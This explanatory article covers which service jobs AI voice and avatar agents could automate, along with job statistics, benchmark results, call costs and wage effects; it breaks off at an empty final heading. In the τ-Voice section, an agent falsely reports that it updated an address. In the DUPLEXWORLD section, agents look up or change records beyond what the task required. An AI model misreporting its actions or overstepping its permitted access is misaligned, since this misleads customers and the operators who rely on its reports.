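# Automation of Face-to-Face and Voice-Based Service Work by Interactive AI Agents, and Which Jobs Are Most Exposed

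## What service workers supply, and what "needing a person" can mean

Automating face-to-face and voice-based service work means giving software the jobs, or parts of jobs, in which a worker deals directly with a customer, patient or pupil. The software is an interactive AI agent, an AI system that converses with a person in real time and can act during the conversation, for instance by looking up an account or making a booking. A voice agent works by speech, usually over the telephone. Some agents also have an avatar, a computer-generated face that speaks and reacts on a screen. Older telephone menus could handle a fixed list of requests, but the newer agents can follow ordinary speech, so they could take on much more work in call centres, tutoring, elder care, reception desks, shops and restaurants.

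People disagree about how far this automation can go, and much of the disagreement is about the claim that certain jobs "need a human presence". People who say this may mean any of four things, all of which are found in one ordinary job. AI agents could meet some of these needs but not others.

In an hour, a receptionist at a medical clinic answers a dozen calls and books or moves eight appointments. She calms a man who is frightened about a scan. She notices that a woman has turned pale and reaches her just before she faints. She takes a paper form from someone and sees that a page is missing. When a patient arrives twenty minutes late, she lets him in because he took two buses to get there, even though the clinic's rule is to rebook anyone more than fifteen minutes late.

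This hour is made up, but most of it is routine. The duties listed in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Receptionists* profile include answering the telephone, scheduling appointments, checking in visitors and entering their details in a database. Health care and social assistance employs 42 percent of the country's receptionists. The list doesn't include the frightened man, the faint or the bent rule. Researchers who score jobs for exposure to AI mostly start from such written descriptions, so their scores probably leave out work that nobody writes down.

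### Four different needs

A service needs live conversation when someone or something must listen and answer in real time, with each reply depending on what the other person has just said. A quick test is whether a form, or an email answered the next day, would work as well. An emergency call taker needs live conversation because the caller may not know which details matter and each question depends on the last answer. A switchboard operator's job doesn't need it, because callers only want the right extension. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects US switchboard jobs to fall by 26 percent between 2025 and 2035, and the technology news site TechInformed reports that the bureau attributes the decline to automated phone systems. Some of the clinic's bookings probably don't need live conversation either, since the patient phones only because the clinic offers no other way to book.

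A job needs bodily presence when a body must be on the spot to lift, wash, hand things over, watch or intervene. Home care plainly needs it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health and Personal Care Aides* profile lists bathing and dressing clients, and aides move people in and out of bed so often that they have to learn lifting techniques to protect their backs. The main duties in the bureau's *Tutors* profile (setting goals, helping with homework, giving feedback, preparing practice questions) can all be done over a video link, although a restless six-year-old may need a tutor in the room.

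This definition does not require the body to be human. A robot that could lift safely would meet it, and vending machines already dispense sandwiches. Sometimes a body is needed only because of a workplace's existing procedures, as when the receptionist takes the form by hand because it is on paper. But when the woman faints, someone has to catch her, even though a camera might detect the faint.

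Human identity is the part of a service's value that depends on the provider being human, however good the words are. If a customer values a service less after learning that a machine spoke every word perfectly, the difference is the value of human identity. A hospital chaplain sitting with a bereaved family is one of the clearest examples. Someone who calls a helpdesk to reset a password may enjoy the worker's kindness and humour, but they called to get their account back, so the service doesn't depend on human identity in the same way.

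The frightened man at the clinic is harder to classify. If he needs facts about the scan and a steady voice, he needs conversation. If he calms down because another person has noticed that he is afraid, a better voice agent won't help him, at least not once he knows what it is. Researchers have to measure which of these people need, usually through the human premium, which is the extra price, or the loss of speed or quality, that people accept to be served by a person.

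Human responsibility is the need for a person who has the legal authority to make a decision and must answer for it. Judges are the standard example, because a sentence passed by anyone else has no legal force, however well reasoned it is. A call-centre worker who refuses a refund is normally applying a policy that the company wrote and answers for. The receptionist who lets the late patient in makes a small decision of her own, since she risks disrupting the clinic's schedule and will have to explain herself if the doctor complains. Software could make the same exception if the clinic specified when to allow it, but the exception would then be part of the clinic's rule.

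### The telephone removed the body first

Telephone customer service separated these needs long before AI. The caller can't see the worker, who may be in the next town or on another continent and can't touch anything at the caller's end. When companies moved service from branch counters to call centres, they had to either stop doing tasks that needed a body or find another way to do them, such as posting the new bank card or sending an engineer. Telephone workers were left with talk and access to the company's records.

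Call-centre workers are not physically present with callers, so anyone who argues that AI cannot replace them must argue that the conversation is too hard for the machine, that callers care whether a human answers, or that some of the decisions require a person who is accountable for them. The same applies to telemarketers, online tutors, and clinic receptionists during the part of each hour they spend on the phone.

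### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A task is one activity within a job, such as checking in a patient, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do, or that people already use it to do. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which range from low to very high and combine five outside measures. The categories are relative, so a "very high" rating means an occupation scores high compared with other occupations, and AI may still be unable to do most of its work. The Bureau also warns that exposure does not imply job loss, and that its categories do not separate automation from assistance.

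Automation means AI does a task from start to finish without a worker. Assistance, which economists often call augmentation, means a worker still does the task and AI does part of it. A voice agent that takes a call and books the appointment is automation, while software that listens in and puts three free slots on the receptionist's screen is assistance. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, built this distinction into their exposure measure. As TechInformed describes it, a task counts for more when people hand it over to Anthropic's model Claude than when they use Claude as a helper.

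AI that assists workers can also eliminate jobs. If each call takes half as long and the number of calls stays the same, the clinic needs half as many hours of staff time to answer them.

A job can survive the automation of most of its tasks. Suppose that calls and bookings fill 60 percent of receptionists' time and that a voice agent takes over all of it. A large clinic with five receptionists has 5 × 0.4 = 2 workers' worth of hours left, so it can cut three posts. A small clinic with one receptionist has only 0.4 of a post's work left, but someone has to be at the desk whenever the clinic is open, so it still employs her full time. Exposure is the same in both clinics. The Bureau concedes that all five measures it combined treat a job as a set of independent tasks and take no account of bottlenecks such as the need to staff the desk.

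Demand for the service also matters. TechInformed points out that customer service representatives and web developers are both in the "very high" category, yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects customer service jobs to fall by about 5 percent by 2035 and web developer jobs to grow by nearly 4 percent. A closer comparison for the clinic is between receptionists and medical secretaries and administrative assistants, whose work overlaps a good deal. In the same projections, receptionist jobs fall by 1.7 percent, while medical secretary and administrative assistant jobs grow by 4.8 percent. This is probably because medical secretaries work in health care, which is growing fast, while more than half of receptionists work elsewhere.

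Employers keep hiring even in a shrinking occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 105,100 openings for receptionists a year, all to replace people who leave. Employers could therefore make the whole projected cut without dismissing anyone, which would be harder on people trying to enter the occupation than on those already in it. Massenkoff and McCrory's data fit this pattern, though weakly. TechInformed reports that they found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release. But they found that workers aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in those occupations at a rate about 14 percent lower than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant.

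The Bureau of Labor Statistics cites truck driving as a job that has outlasted forecasts of its decline. It notes that the number of heavy-truck drivers in the US rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023, while engineers were developing self-driving trucks. This is less reassuring for call-centre workers than it seems, because voice agents already answer calls, while self-driving trucks were still in development throughout those years.

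### The main occupations in official figures

The table covers seven occupations that come up in most discussions of AI and service work. The job counts and growth rates are from the 2025–35 projections, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics released on 27 August 2026 with its news release, *Employment Projections* (2026). Pay is the annual median for May 2025. The pay figure for telemarketers comes from Wagedex and the one for tutors from Office Blues' *Tutors* page. Both sites republish the Bureau's wage data, and Wagedex rounds the median for aides to the nearest thousand. The table gives no pay figure for waiters.

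| Occupation | US jobs, 2025 | Median annual pay, May 2025 | Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | 4,677,100 | about $36,000 | +18.1% |
| Cashiers | 3,106,300 | $32,880 | −6.5% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | $44,770 | −5.3% |
| Waiters and waitresses | 2,284,400 | — | +2.0% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 947,500 | $38,010 | −1.7% |
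| Tutors | 208,400 | $43,350 | −0.2% |
| Telemarketers | 60,900 | $35,450 | −21.4% |
| All occupations | 170,280,800 | $50,980 | +3.5% |

Together the seven account for about 14 million jobs, roughly one in twelve in the country. Most tutors work part time, so the annual figure overstates what a typical tutor earns.

Bodily presence alone does not explain the order of the table, although aides are at one end and telemarketers at the other. Cashiers work in person, yet the Bureau expects their numbers to fall faster than those of customer service representatives. Shopping has moved online, and customers at self-checkouts scan and bag the goods themselves. A worker can be physically present even when the service doesn't need the worker's body. The Bureau attributes the growth in care work mainly to an ageing population and the spread of chronic illness, which have little to do with what machines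 can do.

The projections also assume that technology and productivity will advance at about their historical pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that if technology moved much faster, its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results". The Bureau researches the effects of AI, including agents, but its factsheet *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that it changes the numbers only where the evidence is convincing. For the telephone jobs, then, the table shows roughly what to expect if AI matters about as much as earlier office software did.

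This projection may be too mild. An earlier edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* profile counted 2,982,900 jobs in 2022 and projected a loss of 162,700 by 2032. The new projection starts from 2,666,000 jobs in 2025, which is about 317,000 fewer in three years and nearly twice the loss projected for ten. Data revisions between the two editions may explain part of the difference, and the difference alone does not prove that AI caused the fall.

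## How AI agents hold a spoken or face-to-face conversation

Voice agents may be improving faster than the historical pace that the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes in its projections. Sierra, a company that sells AI agents for customer service, runs a test called τ-Voice, in which voice agents handle simulated service calls. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best score rose from 30 percent in August 2025 to 67 percent in April 2026. Part of the gain came from changes in how the agents work.

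### The older system, step by step

Suppose the man who is frightened about his scan phones the clinic and asks in a shaking voice, "Could I move my scan to, um... the week after next?" An older voice agent handles this with three programs in a row. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. Engineers call this a cascaded system. ChatGPT's first voice feature worked this way (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026).

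The language model can't start its reply until a small program called a turn detector decides that the man has finished. The detector relies mostly on silence, and his "um" and the pause after it sound a lot like the end of a sentence. If it waits only briefly, the agent talks over him before he has named the week, but a longer wait delays every reply in the call. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, describe this as the central problem of OpenAI's earlier voice systems, which they helped to replace.

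After that the delays add up. In an invented but plausible example, the detector waits 0.6 seconds, speech recognition takes 0.2 seconds to finish the transcript, the language model takes 0.7 seconds to write its first sentence, and synthesis takes 0.2 seconds to turn it into sound. The man hears nothing for 1.7 seconds, while a receptionist would have answered in a fraction of a second. He waits even longer if the agent has to check the appointment book first. *Benchmarks*, from LiveKit, a company that makes software for building voice agents, tracks the time to the first complete sentence because the agent can't start talking until then. Producing the first word quickly doesn't by itself shorten the caller's wait.

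The first step transcribes the man's words but not the shake in his voice, so the language model gets the same input it would get from a bored caller. It may well give a brisk, cheerful reply.

Developers still use three-step systems because they can replace each of the three programs separately, and because good language models for the middle step have become cheap. In LiveKit's *Hotel Receptionist* test, which has 100 scenarios ranging from bookings to callers who try to trick the agent, the small open model Gemma 4 31B passed 82 percent. Callers don't seem to mind the three-step design much. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, asks people to carry out the same errand with two unidentified voice agents and choose the one they prefer. In one edition of its *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, a three-step system from ElevenLabs was rated 937, and GPT-Realtime-1.5, an OpenAI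 model that works directly on sound, was rated 1000. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, so a 63-point gap means people would choose the OpenAI model about 59 times in 100.

### Models that work directly on sound

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio, with no transcript in between. This removes two handovers between programs and lets the model receive cues such as a shake in a speaker's voice, though it may not interpret them correctly. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a test that uses real-world speech, found that models were uneven at understanding aspects of speech other than the words. It also found that accents, emotion and noise caused recognition errors that tests on clean speech had missed.

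OpenAI released the speech-to-speech model GPT-Realtime-2 on 7 May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), developers can choose among five levels of reasoning, and the model can say phrases such as "let me check that" while the user waits. DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that the model takes 1.12 seconds to start speaking at the lowest level and 2.33 seconds at the high level, and suggests that live conversation works best with delays below half a second. But more reasoning also raised the model's score on a set of spoken reasoning questions, from 71.8 percent at the lowest level to 96.6 percent at the high level.

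Models of this kind still take turns and wait for silence before replying, so the man's "um" can cause the same error as it did in the older system.

A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time. OpenAI added one, GPT-Live, to ChatGPT on 8 July 2026. Many times a second, the model itself decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool such as a search, without a separate turn detector. When a speaker says "um", it can stay quiet or murmur "mhmm". OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that in early tests by the language-learning company Speak, GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80 percent less than turn-based systems did. Speak is an OpenAI customer, and OpenAI had an incentive to publish a favourable figure.

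A model that has to react many times a second has little time for hard problems, so GPT-Live passes those to a text model (GPT-5.5 when it launched in ChatGPT) and keeps the conversation going in the meantime. Uberti and Malkani explain that the sound travels on its own path, so a slow database can delay the answer that depends on it without making the voice stutter. The system also opens a session with the text model at the start of the call and loads the conversation into it before it has a question to send. They concede that the voice model still "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response", so a caller will notice if a clinic's appointment system takes twenty seconds.

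OpenAI opened an improved version, GPT-Live-1.1, to outside developers in November 2026. OpenAI says the model recognises letters and digits more reliably and follows instructions better, the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技) reports in *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026). Better recognition of letters and digits may be the most important change in the release, because misheard names and account numbers ruin a large share of test calls.

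### Delay and price

OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live-1's voice and charges separately for the text model. Its cost guide for developers gives the example of a 90-second call that costs 7.5 cents for the voice and 2 cents for the text model and tools, a total of 9.5 cents, or about 6.3 cents a minute. OpenAI bills for silence and for the time the text model spends working, so a slow booking system raises the price of a call.

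GPT-Realtime-2's price is harder to work out because OpenAI charges by the token, the small unit in which its models process sound. A minute of the caller's speech is 600 tokens, which costs about 1.9 cents at $32 per million tokens. A minute of the agent's speech is 1,200 tokens, which costs about 7.7 cents at $64 per million. If the caller and agent talk equally long, a minute costs about 4.8 cents. The model also has to process the whole conversation again before each reply, at a much lower rate for the parts it has stored, so long calls cost more per minute than short ones.

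Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* reports independent measurements from November 2026. GPT-Live-1 took 1.24 to 1.34 seconds to produce its first sound and cost 7.5 to 9.7 cents per minute of input audio, depending on the text model it used. Google's equivalent, Gemini 3.8 Live, took 1.18 seconds and cost 1.4 cents, while a version with extended thinking took 1.35 seconds and cost 5.8 cents. All these figures are for spoken reasoning questions, so the models might respond faster during a routine booking.

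By this measure GPT-Live-1 isn't quicker than GPT-Realtime-2, which took 1.14 seconds at its high setting in the same table. That is half the delay reported in May, and the table doesn't explain the improvement. Full duplex probably helps in other ways, by letting the agent murmur, stop when the caller cuts in, or hold back while the caller thinks. The size of that benefit is unclear. OpenAI announced that GPT-Live-1 beat GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30 percentage points on Full Duplex Bench, a test of pauses, turns and interruptions. Artificial Analysis uses part of the same test and found almost no gap, with GPT-Live-1 at 95 to 97 percent and GPT-Realtime-2.1 at 93 to 96 percent. The part it uses may be too easy to show a difference between the models.

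### Can they finish the job?

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether voice agents could complete 278 customer service tasks from retail, airlines and telecoms. In one retail task, a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address in the same call. A language model writes the customer's lines, and a synthetic voice speaks them. After the call, a program checks whether the company's records contain what they should. If the address is wrong, the agent fails the task, even if it was pleasant to talk to.

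Each agent faced two kinds of call. In the clean version, callers had American accents, there was no background noise and nobody interrupted. In the realistic version, callers had various accents and phoned from noisy places over poor connections. They coughed, interrupted, said "mm-hmm" and sometimes spoke to someone else in the room.

xAI's voice agent completed 51 percent of the tasks in clean audio and 38 percent in realistic audio. OpenAI's completed 49 and 35 percent, and Google's 31 and 26 percent. The text model GPT-5, given the same tasks in writing, completed 85 percent.

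This gap probably arose mainly because the voice agents had to answer at once, and less because of poor hearing. GPT-4.1, an older text model that doesn't reason before it answers, completed only 54 percent of the tasks in writing, barely more than the best voice agents did in clean audio. Consistent with this, the biggest jump in Sierra's scores, 29 points in about two months, came later, when xAI added reasoning to its voice model.

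Hearing did matter for identity checks. Ray and colleagues had two people review 91 failed calls, and in 77 of them the agent, not the simulated caller, made the first serious mistake. Most often, the agent couldn't get the caller's name or email address right, even when the caller spelled it out, so the call couldn't proceed. In one call, the agent said it had updated a shipping address when it hadn't, an error a real customer might not have discovered until the parcel failed to arrive.

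Accents affected the agents very differently. In the retail tasks, accents alone lowered xAI's score from 48 to 30 percent, while Google's fell by about one point. The accents were synthetic, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but a company with many immigrant customers should test for this before it picks a supplier. The agents also had different problems with turn-taking. OpenAI's correctly ignored only 6 percent of coughs, murmurs and asides, and xAI's interrupted callers about 84 times per 100 turns.

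*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026), published in August, is a harder test. Its agents answer the phone for a bank, an insurer, a travel platform, a health care organisation and a logistics company, and they also guide a pedestrian through an invented city. The team ran 144 of the 156 scenarios at least five times each on five systems, which did not include GPT-Live. The best system, xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, succeeded on 49 percent of first attempts, compared with 43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 and 40 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live.

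These calls are harder than typical call-centre work. Callers phone only after their request was rejected in self-service, and the agent can't transfer them to a person. The agent should often refuse the request, and on the travel line it should usually change nothing. But in more than 70 percent of travel calls, the four more capable systems looked up or changed records more often than the task required.

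The agents misheard about one in six spoken credentials, such as account numbers. If errors are independent, an agent that needs two credentials from a caller has about a 31 percent chance (1 − 0.83²) of mishearing at least one the first time.

GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed more than twice as many tasks as its smaller "mini" version, although the two scored almost equally on an automatic measure of sound quality. A manager who tries out an agent by phoning it would therefore learn little about how well it completes tasks.

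### Why one success is not enough

Bhosale and colleagues also report how often a system passes the same scenario in all three attempts. For the two leading systems, this rate was roughly half the first-attempt pass rate. GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed 43 percent of scenarios on the first attempt and 21 percent on all three.

The second number matters because businesses get the same request over and over. Two agents might each succeed on half of all calls, but one always succeeds on bookings and always fails on billing disputes, while the other succeeds half the time on everything. The company can give the first agent all the bookings and send the disputes to people. It can't safely give the second agent any calls, because nobody knows beforehand which ones will go wrong, so somebody would have to check them all.

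The agents in the test fall somewhere between these two. If GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the same 43 percent chance of passing every scenario on every run, it would pass all three runs of a scenario only 8 percent of the time (0.43³). It did so 21 percent of the time, so its successes cluster in certain scenarios. Some of the clustering follows the subject of the call, since it passed 67 percent of first attempts on the travel line and 20 percent at the bank. This pattern favors companies that are willing to find out which calls their agent handles well over those that want to use one for every call.

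### Scores since then

The March figures are out of date, so the table gives Artificial Analysis's results from November 2026. The first column comes from a newer version of τ-Voice. The second shows how often the agent ended up taking the right action in live conversations with human participants, who tried to do things like book a dental appointment.

| Voice agent | τ-Voice tasks completed | Success with human participants |
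|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 38.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high reasoning | 39.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol, low reasoning | 59.3% | 90.9% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra, medium reasoning | 74.5% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 68.6% | 89.1% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 94.8% |
| Phonic 1 | 79.9% | 92.3% |

OpenAI's text models Sol and Astra handle the harder reasoning for GPT-Live-1. Switching from one to the other and increasing the amount of reasoning raised GPT-Live-1's score by 15 points, and Google gained even more from extended thinking. The best voice agents have come close to the 85 percent that text models reached on the original test.

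The new scores don't exactly match the old ones. GPT-Realtime-1.5 got 35 percent from Ray and colleagues and 38.8 percent here. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, which Sierra put at 67 percent, seems to be the model that Artificial Analysis lists as Grok Voice 1.0, with 52.1 percent. According to a note on the leaderboard's Chinese edition, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, GPT-Live-1 ran with a differently configured caller and with extra instructions to pass reasoning to the text model, while the other agents had only the shared instructions. A gap of three or four points between two agents may not mean much, but the rise from under 40 percent to over 70 is too large for these differences to explain.

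The second column shows that performance depends heavily on the task. Gemini 3.8 Live did well with nine in ten people who wanted something simple, but failed more than two thirds of the τ-Voice tasks. The cheap model might be enough for a dentist's phone line, but it clearly wouldn't be enough for a telecom company's billing line.

A company's resolution rate, the share of calls its agent finishes without a person, could be higher or lower than any of these scores because the tests did not use real customers. Paid or volunteer participants have no real appointment to lose. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated callers are more patient than real ones and have perfect memories. These callers also speak only English. Real customers forget their order numbers, lose their tempers and hang up, which could lower the rate, but many only want to know the opening hours, which could raise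 it.

### Adding a face

An avatar is usually a separate program attached to the voice agent. It takes the agent's speech in short slices, matches each sound to a mouth shape, and draws the face many times a second, either by moving a three-dimensional model or by generating video that resembles a real person. The program needs the sound before it can draw the mouth, so the system has to delay the voice slightly to keep the two in sync. This adds to a wait that is already about a second.

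Listening is harder to animate than talking. While the user speaks, the agent produces no audio to drive the animation, so its nods, glances and expressions need another source. A simple avatar repeats them in a loop, and may nod pleasantly while someone describes a death in the family. A better one would time them to the user's voice, and a full-duplex model is well suited to this because it processes that voice continuously.

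The agent also needs a camera and a model that can interpret images to react to the user's face. OpenAI launched GPT-Live without video, and its developer page, *GPT-Live 1*, lists images and video as unsupported. An avatar at the clinic's front desk that ran on this model alone couldn't detect a woman turning pale. A developer could add a second model to describe the camera footage in text, but this would add some further delay.

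A face could make people trust an agent more, or make a long silence less awkward. An experiment testing either effect has to keep the voice and words the same and add only the face, because a better script could otherwise produce the same result. A face seems less likely to help the agent finish more tasks, since the test calls failed mostly on reasoning and on misheard names and numbers. A screen would help with names, because the user could see and correct the agent's spelling, but this needs only text.

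## When replacing a service worker pays

An AI agent that fails on half its calls can still save an employer money, as long as workers pick up the calls it fails on. The saving depends on the share of calls the agent resolves, how much the worker and the agent each cost, and how much damage the agent's mistakes do.

### The cost of one contact

For a single contact (one call or chat), h is the cost of having a worker handle it and a is the cost of letting the agent try. The agent finishes a share r of contacts, called its resolution rate, and hands the rest to a worker. It gets a share e of its finished contacts wrong, and each error costs the company an average of L in refunds, repeat calls or lost customers.

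Without the agent, a contact costs h. With the agent, the company pays a every time, pays h for the contacts that the agent hands over, and loses L on those it finishes wrongly. The average cost is then

a + (1 − r) × h + r × e × L

The agent saves money if this is less than h, which simplifies to

r × (h − eL) > a

Each contact the agent finishes saves the company the cost of a worker's time, minus the expected cost of mistakes. Those savings have to cover the cost of every attempt, including the failed ones.

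In an example with invented numbers, an agent costs $0.60 per attempt and finishes half of all contacts. It gets 5 percent of those wrong, and each mistake costs $20, so mistakes cost an average of $1 per finished contact. If a worker costs $6 per contact, the company gains 0.5 × (6 − 1) = $2.50 per attempt and saves $1.90 after paying for the attempt. If the company uses an offshore call centre at $1.50 per contact, it gains only 0.5 × (1.50 − 1) = $0.25 and loses $0.35 per attempt. The agent breaks even against a worker who costs $2.20 per contact.

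A manager who watches only the resolution rate can end up saving less. Suppose the company tells the agent to hand over fewer contacts. The resolution rate rises to 60 percent, but the agent mishandles 10 percent of the contacts it finishes, and the saving on the $6 worker falls from $1.90 to $1.80.

The formula also assumes that workers never make mistakes. If they do, e should be the agent's additional errors, which makes the agent look better. On the other hand, L covers only the company's losses. A customer who spends a morning sorting out a parcel sent to the wrong address loses time that the company may never notice.

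### Real wages and prices

The $6 figure is reasonable for the United States. Customer service representatives earn a median of $44,770 a year, or about $21.50 an hour for full-time work. If a worker finishes five contacts an hour, each contact costs $4.30 in wages, or about $6 after adding 40 percent for benefits, supervision and premises. The five contacts and the 40 percent are assumptions, and h would be much lower at a centre with short calls.

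At 6.3 cents a minute, the rate in the example from OpenAI's cost guide, a six-minute call would cost 38 cents. That leaves 22 cents of the assumed $0.60 for the telephone line, other software and the people who maintain the system. The guide advises developers to compare the cost per successful task, including failed attempts and retries, because a cheap model can cost more overall if it is slow or often fails. At the assumed $0.60 per call, the cost per successful task is a ÷ r, or $1.20, before any losses from mistakes.

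The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicts a much higher figure, with generative AI costing more than $3 per resolution by 2030, which it says is more than many offshore workers cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, AI suppliers to stop subsidising their customers, and companies to give agents more complicated work. The $3 is hard to assess because the announcement doesn't include the calculation. But even at exactly $3, with the same losses from mistakes, the agent would still cost less than any worker who cost more than $4 per contact. The forecast is therefore a better reason to expect offshore jobs to survive than to expect American ones to.

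Low pay protects offshore workers from replacement only while agents are mediocre. At the same $0.60 per attempt, an agent that finished 90 percent of contacts and got 2 percent of them wrong would save $0.39 even against the $1.50 worker.

### Harder calls and posts that can't be divided

So far we have assumed that every call costs the same for a worker to handle. In practice the agent will mostly finish the easy calls. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, points out that success on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases cost more than average, though in a call centre they probably do.

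If half the calls are easy and cost $4 each for a worker to handle, and half are hard and cost $8, the average is still $6. But an agent that finishes only the easy half saves 0.5 × (4 − 1) − 0.60 = $0.90 per contact, less than half the original estimate. The calls left for people cost $8 each, so a manager who budgeted $6 per call would be short of staff.

The company can recover some of this by sorting calls before the agent answers. If it sends the agent only the calls that look easy, and the agent finishes nine in ten of them, the average saving across all calls rises to $1.05. The agent finishes fewer calls than before, but the company no longer pays for attempts on the hard ones.

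A bigger problem for small employers is that h counts as a saving only if the company can stop paying it. The small clinic still needs its only receptionist at the desk for the remaining 40 percent of her work, so it saves no wages and now pays for the agent as well. It may still want the agent for the better service, because callers no longer get an engaged tone and the receptionist has more time for the people in front of her.

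To save wages, the clinic has to merge posts. If it also employs a billing clerk whose remaining work fills 60 percent of a week, one person could sit at the desk and do both jobs (0.4 + 0.6 = 1). That person would have to know billing and put up with constant interruptions, so the jobs may be harder to combine than the sum implies. A call centre with 500 workers can cut posts much more easily because nobody has to be at a particular desk. If the hours of work needed fall by half, it can cut close to 250 posts, allowing for busy periods.

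The economist Alex Imas also argues, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, that companies have most reason to automate jobs made up of only a few tasks. In his example, automating one task costs $10 million. If 19 other tasks still need a person, the company spends the money and still has to pay the worker. If this was the last task that needed a person, the company saves the whole wage. Telephone work fits this description well because it has no physical tasks left. A receptionist who also greets visitors, takes forms and watches the waiting room is safer, even if each of those tasks is simple.

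A company might also put the saved hours into other work, such as phoning customers it had neglected or clearing a backlog of complaints, in which case nobody loses a job.

### How many more contacts would save the jobs

If service becomes cheaper, people may use more of it. The number of workers a company needs depends on the number of contacts multiplied by the worker time each one takes. If an agent halves the worker time per contact, contacts have to double to keep employment unchanged. If it cuts that time by 60 percent, contacts have to rise to two and a half times the old number, and if it cuts it by 90 percent, to ten times.

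Economists usually express this as elasticity, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 percent. Imas gives the standard rule that employment grows if elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. But this rule works only if the price falls as fast as the labour needed per contact. In the $6 example with equally costly calls, worker time per contact falls by half, but the cost falls only from $6 to $4.10 because the company has to pay for the agent and its mistakes. Even if customers got the whole saving, a 32 percent price cut would have to double the number of contacts to keep employment steady, which requires an elasticity of about 1.8.

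Most helplines are already free to call, but callers spend time on hold. An agent that answers immediately at any hour could greatly reduce that wait, and some people who used to give up would then call. But someone whose bank card works has no reason to phone the bank, however pleasant the service is. Demand seems more likely to double for something people want more of, such as tutoring, than for help with a problem they would rather not have.

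The additional calls may also do little to preserve jobs. People with serious problems would mostly have called before, so the new callers probably have simpler questions, which the agent can answer without a worker. Employment could then fall even if contacts doubled.

*AI and jobs*, a research review by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), notes that lower prices can also raise employment in other sectors, where people spend the money they save. This helps a call handler only if she can get one of those jobs.

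### Pay for those who stay

David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the remaining workers could end up with better or worse jobs, depending on which tasks a machine takes over. Their model ranks tasks by the expertise they require. A worker can do any task up to her own level but none above it, and she has to do every task in her job that machines don't. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

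When a machine takes over the hardest tasks in an occupation, people with less expertise can do the rest, so more of them enter and pay falls. When it takes over the easy tasks, workers spend more of their time on work that few others can do. Their pay rises, but the occupation becomes more selective and employs fewer people.

In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson's main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with problems that needed judgement. Their wages rose by 39 percent and their employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks lost the more expert part of their work, such as tracking stock and calculating prices, and kept the counting and shelving. Their wages fell by 13 percent and their employment grew by 175 percent. Thompson told MIT Sloan that satellite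 navigation had a similar effect on taxi drivers, who no longer needed to know the streets.

The pattern also held across 303 US occupations. Autor and Thompson estimated expertise from the words in task descriptions, assuming that expert work needs rarer and more specialised vocabulary. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent.

The wage results seem more useful for call centres than the employment results. Autor and Thompson assume that demand for each occupation's output is elastic, but they concede in a footnote that accounting clerks' jobs may have disappeared because employers did not need more of their work. This seems at least as likely for call handlers. The boom in online shopping probably also contributed to the growth in inventory jobs, and it would have created warehouse work almost regardless of the software used.

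AI could take over either part of a call handler's job. If a voice agent takes password resets and bookings, the handler is left with billing disputes, unusual cases and angry people. She might earn more, but beginners would find it harder to get hired, because call centres would no longer have easy calls to train them on. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) provide some evidence for this in *The Remainder Effect*, which found that employers ask for more detailed skills in job advertisements after they automate.

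If the AI instead listens to the call, finds the fault and puts the answer on the worker's screen, it does the expert part and she only relays the answer to the caller. Almost anyone who speaks clearly could then do the work, so pay would tend to fall even if the company cut no jobs.

Calming an angry customer doesn't fit easily into this account. Autor and Thompson treat greeting customers as a task that any worker can do, and their vocabulary measure would probably give a low score to "calm upset callers", which contains no technical words. But many people are bad at calming customers, and if employers run short of people who can do it, pay could rise even though the measured expertise of the job has fallen.

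Working alongside AI may be temporary. Autor and Thompson compare customer service with chess, where teams of a human and a computer were briefly stronger than either alone, until a human partner no longer improved the computer's play. They think the same may now be happening in customer service.

### Tasks that depend on one another

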